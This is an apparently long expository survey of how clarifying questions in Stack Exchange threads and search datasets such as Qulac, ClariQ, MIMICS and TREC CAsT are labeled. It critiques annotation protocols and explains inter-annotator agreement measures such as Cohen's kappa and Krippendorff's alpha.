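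Accepted answers are also a flawed measure of success. On all three forums, posts were more likely to end with an accepted answer if the poster had answered a clarifying question. This may partly be because only the poster can accept an answer, and posters who come back to reply are also around to accept one. Other posters get a working answer but never accept it. In *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2022) found that 57% of 246,396 Ask Ubuntu posts with at least one answer had no accepted answer. They think users often forget to accept one.

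Gao and colleagues call a clarifying question useful if it helps the post get an answer or get one sooner. They report that 18.1% of Ask Ubuntu posts with a clarifying question received an answer, compared with 14.8% of those without. These percentages are almost certainly wrong, because the paper's other counts imply that about 75% of the posts in the comparison had an answer. It is therefore unclear what the comparison measured.

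Even a sound comparison would mix the effect of the clarifying question with the effect of the post's original quality. Kato, White and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifications and Question Specificity in Synchronous Social Q&A*, studied a company's internal instant-message help system. Vague requests were followed by clarifying questions, long conversations and poor responses. The vagueness probably caused all three, but someone who looked only at outcomes might conclude that clarifying questions do harm.

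Forum data also leaves out posts on which nobody asked anything. In *An empirical study of question discussions on Stack Overflow*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that most discussions under a post begin before the first answer, so a post that somebody answers immediately may never get a clarifying question, even if it needed one. Trienes and Balog note that a helper can build an assumption into the answer instead, as in "Provided you are on system X, the solution is Y". A post that no expert opens gets neither questions nor answers. A system trained on these threads learns mainly from posts that interested someone but that nobody could answer immediately.

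### What annotators can correct afterwards

Annotators who reread a thread can find labeling errors that are visible in its text, such as those caused by a joke, a suggestion, a remark meant for another helper or an edit that answers a different question. Tavakoli and colleagues show one exchange in which the poster responded to the helper's other remarks but ignored the question, and another in which the poster misunderstood it. Annotators can also approve good questions that a rule marked as wrong, as Rao and Daumé III's experts did.

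Annotators can't tell why a poster didn't reply, because a thread looks the same whether its author left, didn't know the answer or fixed the problem alone. They also can't tell whether an informative reply was written out of politeness. The thread doesn't show whether Parker used Terry's answer to rule something out before suggesting a fix, or would have suggested the same fix without it. Yet the annotators on the three forums had to decide whether a reply had been necessary for the accepted answer, which is partly a guess about what would have happened without the reply.

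Rereading also can't recover questions that nobody asked. To study those, researchers would have to sample posts without comments and ask annotators what they would have asked.

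## Crowdsourced labels for clarification in search

Search engine users leave much less of a record than people who post on a forum. They type a few words, perhaps click on something, and seldom explain what they wanted. Researchers who study clarification in search have therefore paid people to write, answer and grade clarifying questions.

### Questions and answers written to order

In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues introduced Qulac, which they believe was the first collection of clarifying questions for search. They started with 198 topics from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search programs on shared tasks. The TREC organizers had listed several needs, or facets, that might lie behind each topic. Someone who types "Neil Young", for example, may want to buy his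 albums, read about his life, find his lyrics or see his tour dates. Qulac treats each of the 762 facets as the need of a different user, so researchers can see how the same question works for several answerers, which they can't do with a forum thread that has one original poster.

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to imagine that they were an assistant such as Microsoft's Cortana and that a user had just asked about the topic. To find out what the user might want, they ran the query through a search engine and scanned the first three pages of results. For a query like "toilet", where the results don't help much, they typed the word and a space into the search box and read the engine's suggestions for completing it. Each worker then wrote six clarifying questions. Two workers covered each topic, and nobody could do more than two topics, so that the wording would vary.

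Two experts read all the questions, marked invalid and duplicate ones, and matched questions to the facets their answers would address. When a facet needed a more specific question, they wrote one. The workers' quota comes to 2,376 questions, but the finished collection has 2,639, so the experts probably wrote at least a tenth of the collection.

In a separate task, workers saw a topic, one of its facets and a single clarifying question, and wrote the reply that a person interested in that facet would give. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, tracked keystrokes and read a tenth of every worker's answers. If they found an invalid answer, they checked everything else that worker had written, removed the invalid answers and banned the worker. The task produced 10,277 question-answer pairs.

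Workers had to mark a question "No answer" if it required information they hadn't been given. The paper describes this tag as a sign that the question is unrelated to what the user wants, but that doesn't follow. A worker who knows only that the user wants to buy Neil Young's albums can't say how much the user would spend or whether they own a record player. A real buyer could answer both questions, and the answers might well improve the results. Some questions with this tag may therefore be good ones that ask about details missing from the worker's one-line description.

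The researchers measured the questions' usefulness by their effect on search results, without asking anyone to rate them. They added a question and its answer to the query, ran the search again, and used TREC's existing judgments to check whether the results suited the facet better. The top result was relevant 18% of the time with the original query alone, 38% with the best question for each case, and 15% with the worst. (The abstract gives the improvement as over 170%, but these figures come to about 107%.) The 38% shows what a perfect choice of question could achieve, since picking the best one required knowing the answers.

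This measure is a flawed test of the question because the search program adds the words of both the question and the answer to the query. A question about dinosaur books therefore steers the search toward books even when the answer is just "no", whereas a person would have learned something from that answer. The program may therefore cause part of the harm attributed to the worst questions.

### How much clarification a request needs

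Qulac covers only requests that could mean several things. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) extended it into ClariQ, which has 298 topics, including 48 with a single clear meaning. Workers wrote and answered questions as they did for Qulac, for a total of 3,304 questions. The main addition is a label for "clarification need".

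Expert annotators turned each keyword query into something a person might say to an assistant. They then scored the request from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (the assistant can't give any answer without asking for clarification). Two annotators scored each request, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Clarification need | Original query | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "worm" | "I'm looking for information on worm" |
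| 3 | "von willebrand disease" | "What is von Willebrand Disease?" |
| 2 | "gmat prep classes" | "How to prepare for the GMAT?" |
| 1 | "average charitable donation" | "What is average charitable donation?" |

The label describes the request rather than any particular question, so a request labeled 4 can still get a useless question. A label of 1 means that even a well-written question is probably a waste of time. Annotators can't express this when they have to pick the best question from a list.

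The 4 for "worm" makes sense, since the user could mean an animal or a computer virus. The 3 for von Willebrand disease is harder to explain, because an assistant could just say what the disease is. The annotators may have been thinking of the original query, which doesn't show whether the searcher wants a definition, the symptoms or a treatment. Rewriting also broadened the GMAT request, since the searcher had asked for classes. It is therefore unclear whether a score describes the searcher's query or the annotator's version of it.

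ClariQ scores questions by their effect on search results, as Qulac does, and compares them with asking nothing. One of its measures gives 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result is in second place, and so on. On the test topics, the average was 0.322 without a question and 0.488 with the best possible question. Six systems, all now obsolete, scored between 0.304 and 0.322. None did better than asking nothing on this measure, though some did slightly better on others.

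The researchers also had annotators read 120 pairs of complete conversations from two of the systems and say which system asked "better (or more reasonable)" clarifying questions. The system that had done better in the automatic test won 56% of the time. The researchers see this as support for their automatic measure, but with only one judgment per pair, the result could easily be due to chance. The same system also won 56% to 59% of the comparisons on how human, engaging, interesting and knowledgeable it seemed, so the annotators may have formed one general impression and applied it to every item.

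Under an earlier plan for the ClariQ competition, people who talked to a system would have rated each of its questions for relevance and naturalness (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020, *ConvAI3*). In the plan's example, a user types "Zurich zoo" to find out how many elephants the zoo has. The system asks whether the user wants the opening hours, and then whether they want the number of elephants. *ConvAI3* describes this conversation as relevant but unnatural, because it has turned into a guessing game. Relevance here includes whether the question "helps ranking", which is close to what other protocols call usefulness.

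### Grading Bing's panes in four steps

Bing's clarification panes gave researchers questions that a working search engine had put to real searchers. MIMICS-Manual, the hand-labeled part of MIMICS, has 2,832 panes for 2,464 queries. The annotators attended online meetings, read a long set of guidelines and practiced before they started. They labeled each pane in four steps:

1. They skimmed a few pages of Bing's results for the query, to learn what the searcher might have meant.
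2. They labeled the clarifying question Good, Fair or Bad, without seeing the candidate answers. A Good question accurately addresses the different intents behind the query and is fluent and grammatical. An acceptable question that falls short on one of these points is Fair, and anything worse is Bad.
3. The candidate answers then appeared, and the annotators labeled them as a set. To be Good, the set had to meet every criterion on a list that included usefulness, coverage, diversity, grammar and order of importance.
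4. They clicked on each candidate answer and labeled the results page it led to. The page was Good if a searcher could easily find what they needed, for instance in the top three results, and Fair if it was useful but took more effort.

Each label is the majority vote of at least three annotators. Zamani and colleagues hid the candidate answers in step 2 so that the answers wouldn't affect the question's label. Otherwise, good answers could raise the grade of a poor question. "Which monitor are you looking for?" is rather vague by itself, but buttons for computer monitors, baby monitors and heart monitors would make its purpose obvious. However, Bing users see the question and the buttons together, so annotators in step 2 rated the question in a form that users didn't see. Their labels may be more informative about a voice assistant, which might ask the question without listing answers.

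Step 4 came from interviews in which searchers said that the page they reached after clicking affected how useful they found the pane. An annotator could rate such a page from the search results alone, but couldn't know which of the needs behind an answer the searcher had, so the guidelines require a Good page to serve all of those needs.

Almost every answer set was rated around Fair and almost every landing page Good, which makes it hard to compare one pane with another. Annotators rarely chose Good for answer sets because few sets could meet every criterion with at most five answers. On a scale where Bad is 0, Fair is 1 and Good is 2, answer sets averaged 0.95 to 1.17, depending on the number of answers, and landing pages averaged about 1.9.

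The question label has a different problem because only 342 of the 2,832 panes had a real question. In the other 2,490, Bing showed the line "select one to refine your search", which the annotators did not have to grade.

### Three tasks for the same panes

MIMICS-Manual is also of little use for choosing between panes, because only 66 of its queries have several panes with different quality labels. For *MIMICS-Duo*, Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues (2022) therefore collected new labels for 1,034 panes, covering 306 queries with three to eight panes each. The panes came from a part of MIMICS that records clicks, so researchers could compare the labels with searchers' behavior.

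Crowdworkers saw the query and summaries of its top eight search results, then did one of three tasks. For the star ratings, they saw all the clarification panes for a query side by side and rated each pane from one to five stars. For the quality labels, they saw a single pane and rated the whole pane and each candidate answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For the aspect labels, they saw a single pane and rated how much they agreed that it had high coverage, had high diversity, was understandable and listed its answers in the correct order. They also saw examples of good and bad panes to explain each aspect.

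Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues showed the clarification panes side by side to imitate searchers' clicks. But a searcher normally sees only one pane and can't know that a better one exists. The design resembles a ranking task more than a search, which helps when the aim is to choose the best pane for a query.

People don't rate the question by itself in any of the three tasks. The average rating of a pane's candidate answers correlated strongly with the rating of the whole pane (0.71, where 1 is perfect), so the quality label probably reflects the answers more than the question. The questions could hardly account for many of the differences in the panes' ratings, because the 1,034 panes share only 22 distinct questions.

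The researchers took many precautions against careless work. Workers had to live in one of six mainly English-speaking countries and have at least 5,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 95%. They had to find an irrelevant summary mixed in with the eight real ones, answer a trap question such as "What is 2+2?", and pass a test to keep out bots. In the star-rating task, they also had to write down how many panes they saw. The researchers blocked anyone who failed a check, discarded all work finished in under 90 seconds, and checked a tenth of the submissions by hand.

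These checks catch people who aren't reading, but not those who read everything and still misjudge what searchers want. They may also miss someone who finds the irrelevant summary and then clicks "good" without thinking about the pane.

Workers earned $0.45 for a set of star ratings, $0.72 for a quality task and $0.95 for an aspect task. Rao and Daumé paid $0.05 for five items about a product question. The whole collection cost $9,880. Paying three workers for each task would have cost about $5,600 in total, so much of the rest presumably went on extra workers to settle disagreements, pilot studies and fees.

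Despite this expense, the quality labels do little to distinguish the panes. Workers rated 55% of them good, 22% very good, and fewer than 4% bad or very bad. For 167 of the 306 queries, two or more panes tied for the highest quality label. Even when workers saw the panes side by side, two or more tied for the most stars on 154 queries.

The panes may really have been similar in quality. Bing had already chosen to show all of them to searchers, so it had probably filtered out the worst candidates. Another possible cause is that each worker could take part only once in each task. If each worker therefore rated only one pane, they had no chance to learn what a typical pane looks like, and "good" is a natural choice for anything without an obvious fault.

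The aspect labels differ more from one another:

| The pane... | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| has high coverage | 17% | 12% | 71% |
| has high diversity | 18% | 15% | 67% |
| is understandable | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| has the correct order | 14% | 40% | 45% |

Nearly all the panes were understandable, so the statement about understandability is useful for little more than finding broken panes. The 40% who neither agreed nor disagreed about the order of the answers probably didn't know which answer most searchers would want, which Bing can learn from clicks. Raters disagreed most with the statements about coverage and diversity, and panes with high coverage tended to get the best overall ratings.

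### What goes with a high usefulness label

In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used MIMICS-Manual and MIMICS-Duo to find out what useful clarifying questions have in common. They define a useful question as one that leads to higher user satisfaction, and they measure satisfaction with the quality labels in those collections. Those labels came from trained annotators and crowdworkers, not from searchers reporting their own satisfaction, so the findings are about which questions outside annotators approve of.

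Their main conclusion, based on the templates Bing fills in to make its questions, is that specific questions are more useful than general ones. The table adds the number of panes from Zamani and colleagues. For MIMICS-Duo, "Good" refers to the whole pane.

| Question | Panes in MIMICS-Manual | Good in MIMICS-Manual | Good in MIMICS-Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like to do with X? | 60 | 100% | 100% |
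| What would you like to know about X? | 158 | 94% | 75% |
| Which X are you looking for? | 22 | 68% | 83% |
| Which X do you mean? | 76 | 100% | 50% |
| What are you trying to do? | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Who are you shopping for? | 7 | 57% | No panes |

Rahmani and colleagues rank the templates by adding the two percentages. They conclude that questions seeking detail do better than questions like the last two, which they say merely rephrase the user's need. The evidence for this is thin. "What are you trying to do?" got the lowest possible score in one collection, based on three panes, and the highest possible score in the other. "Who are you shopping for?" ranks near the bottom partly because it has only one percentage to add.

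People could also disagree about which questions are specific. "What would you like to know about X?" would score low on Rao and Daumé's scale because it fits any query, while "Who are you shopping for?" only makes sense for products. But the templates at the top of the table name the subject of the query, and the annotators may have liked that.

Labels that the table leaves out may be better evidence for the conclusion. Rahmani and colleagues count 575 question labels in MIMICS-Manual, although only 342 panes have a real question, and the averages Zamani and colleagues report fit the larger number. At least 233 labels must therefore belong to "select one to refine your search", which annotators weren't supposed to grade. Working back from the published percentages, at least 224 of those labels were Fair, while 303 of the 326 questions in the table were Good. Annotators clearly preferred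 a real question to a line that fits every query, but it is much less clear whether they preferred a specific question to a general one.

This pattern also makes the labels easy to predict. A rule that labels the generic line Fair and every real question Good would be right at least 91% of the time. Rahmani and colleagues trained several programs to predict the labels, and BERT got an F1 score of 0.93 from the text alone. It may have learned little more than how to recognize the generic line.

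They also found that panes with only two candidate answers got the lowest ratings in both collections. In MIMICS-Duo, 65% of these panes were rated Good, compared with 85% of those with five answers. Workers in MIMICS-Duo saw the answers, so they may have given higher ratings because more answers can cover more needs. In MIMICS-Manual, however, annotators labeled the question before they saw the answers, so the number of answers can't have influenced them. Panes with two answers may have had the generic line more often.

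The paper also reports that questions got better labels when they were longer and when a program rated their tone as more positive and more subjective. But MIMICS-Duo has only 22 distinct questions, so any such result compares a few templates, and a template can do well for reasons unrelated to its tone.

Annotators rated questions for shorter queries as more useful, probably because shorter queries leave more unsaid. The abstract says that more ambiguous queries benefit from clarification, but the analysis found that questions got better labels when the query had one meaning with several facets than when it had several distinct meanings. In Qulac, by contrast, the best clarifying questions improved the search results more for queries with distinct meanings. Both results can be right if most people who type an ambiguous word want the same thing. Annotators may then see little point in asking,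 while Qulac gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one.

Rahmani and colleagues showed 50 examples to seven experts and asked which features make a question useful. The experts put naturalness first and also valued relevance, but they put coverage near the bottom. In MIMICS-Duo, however, coverage was more closely linked to overall quality than diversity or understandability was. The results probably differ because people were judging different things. A set of buttons can cover five needs at a glance, but a question that mentions all five is tiresome to read.

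### Clarifying questions in a TREC conversation

Bing's panes appear after a single query, but an assistant may need to ask a clarifying question partway through a conversation. TREC's 2022 Conversational Assistance Track included a task in which systems proposed clarifying questions at different points in a conversation. NIST's *TREC 2022 Conversational Assistance Track Mixed Initiative Task Results* (2022) lists seven entries from four research groups.

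*CAsT-ReGIn*, a public collection of labels for the track, contains the human judgments. Crowdworkers read the conversation so far and scored the top question from each entry on three scales, slightly shortened here.

| Score | Relevance | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Follows on, and it is clear why the system asks | Adds something interesting | Open-ended |
| 2 | Follows on, but it is not clear why the system asks | Adds something new but not useful | Offers three or more options |
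| 1 | Only vaguely related | Adds something new that makes no sense here | Offers two options, or yes and no |
| 0 | Unrelated | Asks for something already said | Offers no options |

There is no separate scale for usefulness. The top two novelty labels come closest, because they distinguish new information that helps the conversation from new information that doesn't. But the organizers counted any label of 2 or more as a success when they scored the systems. A question that workers called new "but not useful" therefore passed on novelty, and one that seemed to have no purpose could pass on relevance.

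The diversity scale doesn't measure how good a question is. Parker's open-ended question about the Ubuntu version would get a 3 and the question about one exact configuration would get a 1, which happens to be the right order. But if a query has exactly two meanings, the natural question is which one the person wants, and a question like that, such as *PAQA*'s about the men's or the women's World Cup, would get a 1 and fail.

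Between five and ten workers judged the questions for each topic. To filter out careless workers, the organizers picked some obviously poor questions and graded these themselves. If a worker disagreed with the organizers' grades, the organizers discarded all of that worker's judgments for the topic. The final label was the most common one or, if there was no clear majority, the average.

This filter works only if the organizers' grades are beyond dispute. Their example of a poor question is "Are you looking for a specific web site", which they expected workers to call irrelevant or only partly relevant at one point in a TREC conversation. Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues list nearly the same question, about a specific web page, among the relevant ones for the query "dinosaur". A worker who gave the question a 2 because searchers often want a particular site was not necessarily careless,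 though it may well have been a bad question in that conversation. Discarding such workers makes people seem to agree more than they do.

In 2023, TREC replaced the track with one on personalized assistants. As *TREC iKAT 2023* (2024) explains, systems in the new track also receive a short profile of the user, which includes details such as their tastes and limitations. This changes which clarifying questions are worth asking. Asking a student who is looking for a university what kind of climate they prefer may be sensible, but not if the profile already includes that preference. An annotator who sees only the conversation would not know the question had been answered and would give it the top score for novelty.

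## How far annotators agree, and why they disagree

Two annotators who follow the same instructions often give a clarifying question different labels. Most studies report how often their annotators agreed, but they measure it in different ways. The same set of labels can score 0.90 on one measure and below zero on another.

### Five measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people sometimes agree by luck. Two annotators who answer yes-or-no items by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

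Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Pe depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If one says "useful" 60% of the time and the other 70%, we would expect both to say "useful" by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the items and "not useful" on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so Pe is 0.54.

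Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators, who don't have to be the same people for every item. For each item, it measures the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two annotators call a question Good and a third calls it Fair, one pair in three agrees. Pe is calculated from how often the annotators as a group used each label.

Randolph's kappa sets Pe to 1 divided by the number of labels, however often the annotators used each one. Pe is therefore 0.5 for a yes-or-no item and 0.2 for a five-step scale.

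Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Researchers can also choose how much weight to give each disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, weighting by the square of the distance makes a 0 against a 4 count sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. The other measures, in their basic form, count both disagreements equally.

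If two annotators judge 100 clarifying questions, they might both call 90 of them useful and disagree on the other ten, with each annotator calling five of those useful. Raw agreement is then 0.90. Each annotator says "useful" 95 times, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the agreement they reached. Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Randolph's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

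The table compares this case with one in which the annotators also disagree on ten questions but agree that 45 are useful and 45 are not.

| Measure | 90 useful, 10 split | 45 useful, 45 not useful, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both answers for the first case are defensible. Each annotator rejected five questions, all of which the other accepted, so kappa is negative and the labels don't help identify the bad questions. But if the system really does ask good questions nearly all the time, the annotators had few chances to agree on a bad one, and it seems harsh to count that against them. The labels are still reliable for estimating roughly what share of the questions are useful, since both annotators put it at 95%.

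Raw agreement can even rise when an annotator doesn't read the questions. If one of the two had clicked "useful" every time without reading, they would have agreed on 95 questions instead of 90, but Cohen's kappa would have been 0.

### The published figures

The table gives the agreement figures from five of the main studies.

| Study | Label | Choices | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Daumé III | Best question | 10 | Cohen's kappa | 0.15 |
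| | Valid question | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |
| | One expert's "best" is "valid" to the other | 2 | Not specified | 0.87 |
| Rao and Daumé | Relevance | 2 | Platform's confidence score | 0.92 |
| | New information | 2 | Platform's confidence score | 0.84 |
| | Specificity | 5 | Platform's confidence score | 0.72 |
| | Usefulness | 5 | Platform's confidence score | 0.65 |
| Zhang and Zhu | Grammar | 2 | Randolph's kappa | 0.933 |
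| | Relevance | 2 | Randolph's kappa | 0.853 |
| | New information | 2 | Randolph's kappa | 0.701 |
| | Logicality | 2 | Randolph's kappa | 0.659 |
| | Specificity | 5 | Randolph's kappa | 0.546 |
| Zamani and colleagues (MIMICS-Manual) | All labels together | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.63 |
| Tavakoli and colleagues (MIMICS-Duo) | Star ratings | 5 | Mean agreement | 73% |
| | Overall quality | 5 | Mean agreement | 74% |
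| | Aspects | 5 | Mean agreement | 77% |

Readers can safely compare agreement figures from the same study for labels with the same number of choices. For instance, Zhang and Zhu's annotators agreed more about relevance than about logicality. Comparing figures across studies usually requires conversion, and sometimes the papers don't give enough information to do it.

Randolph's kappa is easy to convert to raw agreement because it uses a fixed value for chance agreement (Pe). Zhang and Zhu had two annotators grade each question, and their kappas imply that both gave the same grade about 97% of the time for grammar, 93% for relevance, 85% for new information, 83% for logicality and 64% for specificity.

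Zhang and Zhu conclude that agreement was at least moderate on every criterion, based on a table that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". But Randolph's kappa is higher than Cohen's when most of the labels are the same, so applying these grades to it can overstate agreement. If both annotators called 95% of the questions relevant, raw agreement of 93% would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.23. If they called 93% relevant, it would be about 0.44. The systems in that study scored between about 0.9 and 1 for relevance, so Cohen's kappa for relevance could be in this range.

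Rao and Daumé's figures are confidence scores from Figure Eight, the platform they used, not kappas. The score is the share of workers who chose the most popular answer, weighted by the platform's estimate of each worker's reliability. With five workers and equal weights, the score on a yes-or-no item can't fall below 0.6, because at least three workers must choose the same answer. If all five guessed, the score would average 0.69 on a yes-or-no item and 0.46 on a five-step scale.

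Correcting for these averages, as kappa corrects for chance, gives about 0.74 for relevance, 0.49 for new information, 0.48 for specificity and 0.36 for usefulness. Usefulness has the lowest agreement with or without this correction. The corrected figures are rough because they assume equal weights and even guessing, but they cast doubt on Rao and Daumé's explanation that agreement on new information was high because the criterion is not very subjective. Workers may have agreed about new information no more than about specificity, and only seemed to because they had fewer answers to choose from.

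Zamani and colleagues report agreement of 63.23% for MIMICS-Manual, but this figure combines the labels for questions, answer sets and landing pages, so it does not show how far annotators agreed on the questions. It is also corrected for chance, so raw agreement must have been higher, and the figure is not comparable to the MIMICS-Duo percentages.

Another reason the MIMICS-Duo figures are hard to interpret is that Tavakoli and colleagues call them mean agreement but don't give a formula. If three workers labeled every item and the 73% is the average share who chose the most common label, it is close to the minimum of 67% (two out of three), and all three workers agreed on only about 20% of the items. If it is instead the average share of pairs of workers who agreed, as in Fleiss' kappa, all three agreed on about 60%.

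### Where the 0.15 comes from

The lowest figure in the table is 0.15, for the best question. Rao and Daumé III don't report how often their two experts chose the same question, but it can be worked out from other numbers in the paper.

The 17.5% score of a random pick implies that they did so for about 25% of the posts. With ten candidates in random order, chance agreement is 10%, so kappa is

(0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.17

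This is close to the reported 0.15, which would correspond to agreement on 23.5% of the posts. The small difference may come from rounding or a slightly different calculation of chance agreement.

The same approach works for "valid". The two experts agreed that 26.4% of the candidates were valid. If each expert marked the same number of candidates as valid, a kappa of 0.58 would mean that each chose about 3.6 of the ten questions on average, and that they gave the same label to about 81% of the candidates.

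It is unclear whether the 0.87 is also a kappa or just a percentage, but this makes little difference. If it is a percentage, correcting for the roughly 36% chance that an expert would accept a random candidate still gives about 0.80. The experts seldom chose the same question, but each usually found the other's choice acceptable.

### Why annotators disagree

A low kappa doesn't reveal its cause. At least five causes are plausible for clarifying questions, and they call for different remedies.

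The first reason is that a request may have several equally good questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement over the best one. If each expert had picked the "best" question at random from their own list of valid ones, they would have agreed on roughly 20% of the posts. They actually agreed on about 25%. Each expert did favor the question that a forum user had originally asked, choosing it about twice as often as they would have at random. Apart from that, their preferences had little in common.

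To check whether two experts disagree only because they find several questions equally good, researchers could give them the same posts again a few weeks later. An expert with no clear favorite will often pick a different question the second time. If both experts repeat their first choices, they have settled opinions that differ, and the disagreement must have another cause.

Vague scale steps also cause disagreement. On Rao and Daumé's usefulness scale, workers judge whether a "large" or a "small" number of buyers would want the answer, but the instructions don't define "large". Two workers who expect the same number of buyers to care can therefore choose different steps. They mostly choose neighboring steps, and often one annotator is consistently stricter than another but ranks the questions in the same order. A measure that counts near misses as partial agreement, such as Krippendorff's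 alpha with distances, should then be much higher than one that doesn't.

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, offer some indirect evidence about which labels are subjective. They had language models repeat the MIMICS-Duo tasks and compared the results with the majority labels from people. The models often confused neighboring values, such as 3 and 4. Tavakoli and Zamani single out the star ratings and the order of the candidate answers as labels that require fine distinctions. GPT-4o, which generally came closest to the human labels, did worst on the order of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.13 when it had seen examples. But it did better on the star ratings (0.33) than on overall quality (0.22). These figures do not measure human disagreement, because a model can fail to match people on a label even when people agree with each other.

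Annotators may also imagine different people answering the questions. Two raters who disagree about whether Terry is a beginner can rank questions (a) and (c) in opposite orders, and partial credit for near misses does not fix that. To test for this, researchers could give half of the annotators a sentence about Terry's experience. If those annotators agree with each other more than the rest do, the missing description was part of the problem. Researchers could also ask every annotator how likely Terry is to know the answer, separately from how much the answer would help.

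Some annotators lack the knowledge to judge the question. Rao and Daumé III's experts were Unix administrators, but half of the posts came from Super User, which also takes questions about Windows. If lack of knowledge was a problem, the experts should have agreed less on the Super User posts than on the Ask Ubuntu and Unix posts, but the paper doesn't give agreement by forum.

Ignorance can also raise agreement. People who know nothing about kernels might all be impressed by question (c) because it sounds expert. High agreement among crowdworkers therefore does not prove that they understood a technical question, and researchers need to compare their labels with those of a few experts.

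The last cause is carelessness. Careful annotators disagree mostly on hard items, but someone who clicks at random also disagrees with the others on easy ones. Researchers can compare each worker with four others when every item has five labels, as in Rao and Daumé's study, but if there are only two labels, they can't tell which worker was careless. MIMICS-Duo checked for careless workers more directly, using trap questions and time limits.

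### Agreeing on whether to ask

In one recent test, people agreed much more on whether a request was ambiguous than on which question was best. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, built a dataset for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. In one example, the assistant recommends two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card". The assistant can't tell which card the user means, so it should ask.

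Two of the researchers independently labeled 80 such requests as clear or ambiguous. According to the dataset, 20 were ambiguous, 40 were obviously clear, and 20 looked ambiguous but were clear from the conversation. An example of the last kind is "When are the services of this division available?" from a user who has already said "I work in the Northeast division". The annotators disagreed on four requests, and Cohen's kappa was 0.875.

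This figure depends heavily on which requests were included. Without the 40 obviously clear ones, kappa would be about 0.80. All four disagreements were among the 20 requests that only looked ambiguous. The annotators agreed on 80% of these, but if both called the other 16 clear, kappa for this group alone would be zero or slightly negative. The high overall figure shows that they could tell typical ambiguous requests from typical clear ones, but it is weak evidence of agreement on borderline cases, where an assistant most needs guidance. The annotators had also helped design the dataset, so they probably shared an understanding of "ambiguous" that outsiders would not have.

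The difference from the 0.15 is partly due to the task. Annotators can disagree in more ways when choosing among ten questions than when making a yes-or-no judgment, especially if several of the ten are good.

Agreement also depends on the kind of request. He and colleagues also had the two annotators each write a clarifying question for the 20 ambiguous requests. The wording overlapped a good deal, with an F1 score of 0.774, and when the researchers compared each pair by hand, they found that both questions asked about the same thing and listed the same options. So people can agree on what to ask when a request has one obvious gap. Terry's post lacks many details, so two competent helpers could reasonably ask about different ones first.

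### Ways to raise agreement

One remedy is to merge scale steps. Rao and Daumé reduced their five usefulness steps to two (3 and 4 against the rest). Merging steps raises raw agreement even if nobody judges any better. Workers choosing at random would agree 20% of the time on the five-step scale and 52% of the time after this merger. Rao and Daumé don't report agreement on the merged scale, so it is unclear whether merging helped beyond this increase in chance agreement.

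The merger also removes some disagreements that matter more than some it keeps. If one worker thinks a question is off topic (0) and another thinks it would help a small number of buyers (2), they now count as agreeing. But a 2 and a 3 still count as opposites, though they differ only in whether the question would help a "small" or a "large" number of buyers, perhaps the vaguest boundary on the scale. Rao and Daumé could have defined that boundary more clearly, for instance as one buyer in ten, or kept the five steps and reported a measure that gives partial credit when ratings are close.

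Hiring more annotators doesn't make any two of them agree more often, but it makes their average more stable. If the scores of two annotators correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k annotators should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.3, the formula gives 0.68 for groups of five and 0.81 for groups of ten. It assumes that annotators make unrelated errors. If most of them wrongly take Terry for an expert, a larger group will reproduce the mistake more reliably.

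Both MIMICS-Manual and MIMICS-Duo used extra annotators only for items on which the first ones disagreed. This saves money and gives every item a label. But the majority label doesn't show whether three people agreed immediately or five people were needed and it won by a single vote. With enough extra votes, an item would get a majority label even if annotators chose at random.

Another approach is adjudication, in which annotators discuss their disagreements or a third person decides. In the study of three Stack Exchange forums, discussion and relabeling raised agreement from 65% of the comments to 97%. Discussion can correct mistakes, for example if one annotator has overlooked a line in the thread, but it can also let the more confident person win. The 65% is the better guide to how often two new annotators would agree without talking to each other, though they might do somewhat better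 because the guidelines had since improved.

Training and detailed guidelines should help most with vague steps, but none of the studies in the table had trained and untrained people label the same questions, so it is unclear how much training helps. Training can also lead annotators to agree on a somewhat arbitrary rule, such as Zhang and Zhu's rule about the color of a "blue chair".

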